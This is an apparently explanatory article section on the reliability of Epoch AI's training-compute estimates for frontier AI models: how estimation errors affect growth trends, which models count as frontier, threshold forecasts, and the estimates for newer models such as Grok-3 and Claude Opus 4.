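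A comparison of two models gives much less protection. To check its finding of 4- to 5-fold annual growth, Epoch AI started from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020 and projected the size of the largest model in December 2023. It got 4 × 10^25 FLOP with 4-fold growth and 8 × 10^25 with 5-fold growth. Epoch AI considered both close to the "actual amount" used for Gemini Ultra, but that was its own estimate of 5 × 10^25. Growth from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra is 4.3-fold a year with that estimate and 5.1-fold with the earlier figure of 9 × 10^25. The check supports the general range but can't show which end is right, and it is partly circular if Epoch AI's guesses about Google's hardware reflected what seemed normal for the period.

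Errors can also affect which models are included in a trend. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute at release. If two models each took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but one is estimated at 6 × 10^25 and the other at 1.5 × 10^25, only the first may make the top five. The errors then no longer cancel, and frontier models appear to have used somewhat more compute than they did. This would raise the estimated growth rate if imputed figures are more common among recent models, and lower it if they are more common in the middle of the period.

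### Forecasts

The number of models above a compute threshold is harder to forecast than the growth in the largest model's compute. In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. It then used the historical spread of compute among notable models to estimate how many others would be near it. The median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 forecast ranged from about 60 to more than 500 across scenarios.

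Many notable models lack a compute figure. For 2023, Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models but had compute figures for only 44. It argued that the gap hardly matters, because forecasts starting from the two counts give similar totals for 2030, 155 and 140 models a year. But those totals cover models of every size, and if the missing models are mostly large closed ones, the forecast could still include too few models that use the most compute.

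At the 4.6-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's median scenario, a compute estimate that is 2.2 times too high puts a model about six months ahead of its true place on the trend, and one that is 5 times too high puts it about 13 months ahead. Such errors would matter little for a five-year forecast, but a great deal for predicting whether a model will pass a threshold by next summer.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a forecasting question about a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Its background section states that most developers keep their exact compute secret, and it uses Epoch AI's estimates for the size of existing models.

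### Studies of compute and capability

Epoch AI follows its own rule of excluding imputed estimates from studies of how benchmark scores depend on compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, the source of the 12-point slope on GPQA Diamond, leaves out many of the best models, such as o1, because Epoch AI lacks compute estimates for them. Epoch AI also leaves the compute column blank for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its table of GPQA Diamond results, although its database has imputed figures for both.

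Other researchers who download the database have to remove those figures themselves. Epoch AI recommends filtering by the field that records the estimation method. This is safer than filtering out estimates graded "Speculative", which Epoch AI marks with a question mark on its graph. That grade also covers estimates from leaks or partial information about hardware, which a researcher might want to keep. Filtering by it would also miss GPT-4 Turbo and GLM-4-Plus, which were graded "Unknown" in the early-2025 copy.

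### Estimates for newer models

For newer closed models, Epoch AI has relied more on hardware, spending and the models' predecessors. It estimated that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 chips and on xAI's statements about earlier models, according to *Compute-intensive models*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments on cost.

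Some of the newer estimates still depend indirectly on older benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives speculative figures of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4. It reasoned that Anthropic may have scaled up Sonnet 4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet. If the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is too high, both newer figures may be too high as well, though neither is labeled "imputed from benchmark scores".

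Some other models have no numerical estimate, only a judgement about whether their training compute exceeds a threshold. Epoch AI placed GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then. The first reason is weak, since Epoch AI later argued that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 despite outperforming it.

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a model from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at 5-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, the largest run would have passed 10^27 FLOP around the end of 2025 and reached about 3 × 10^27 by September 2026. Either growth has slowed since Grok 4, or developers have trained larger models without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate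 their compute. It is hard to tell which from benchmark scores, because the newest models reason at length and are well over a year newer than the models Epoch AI used for calibration.
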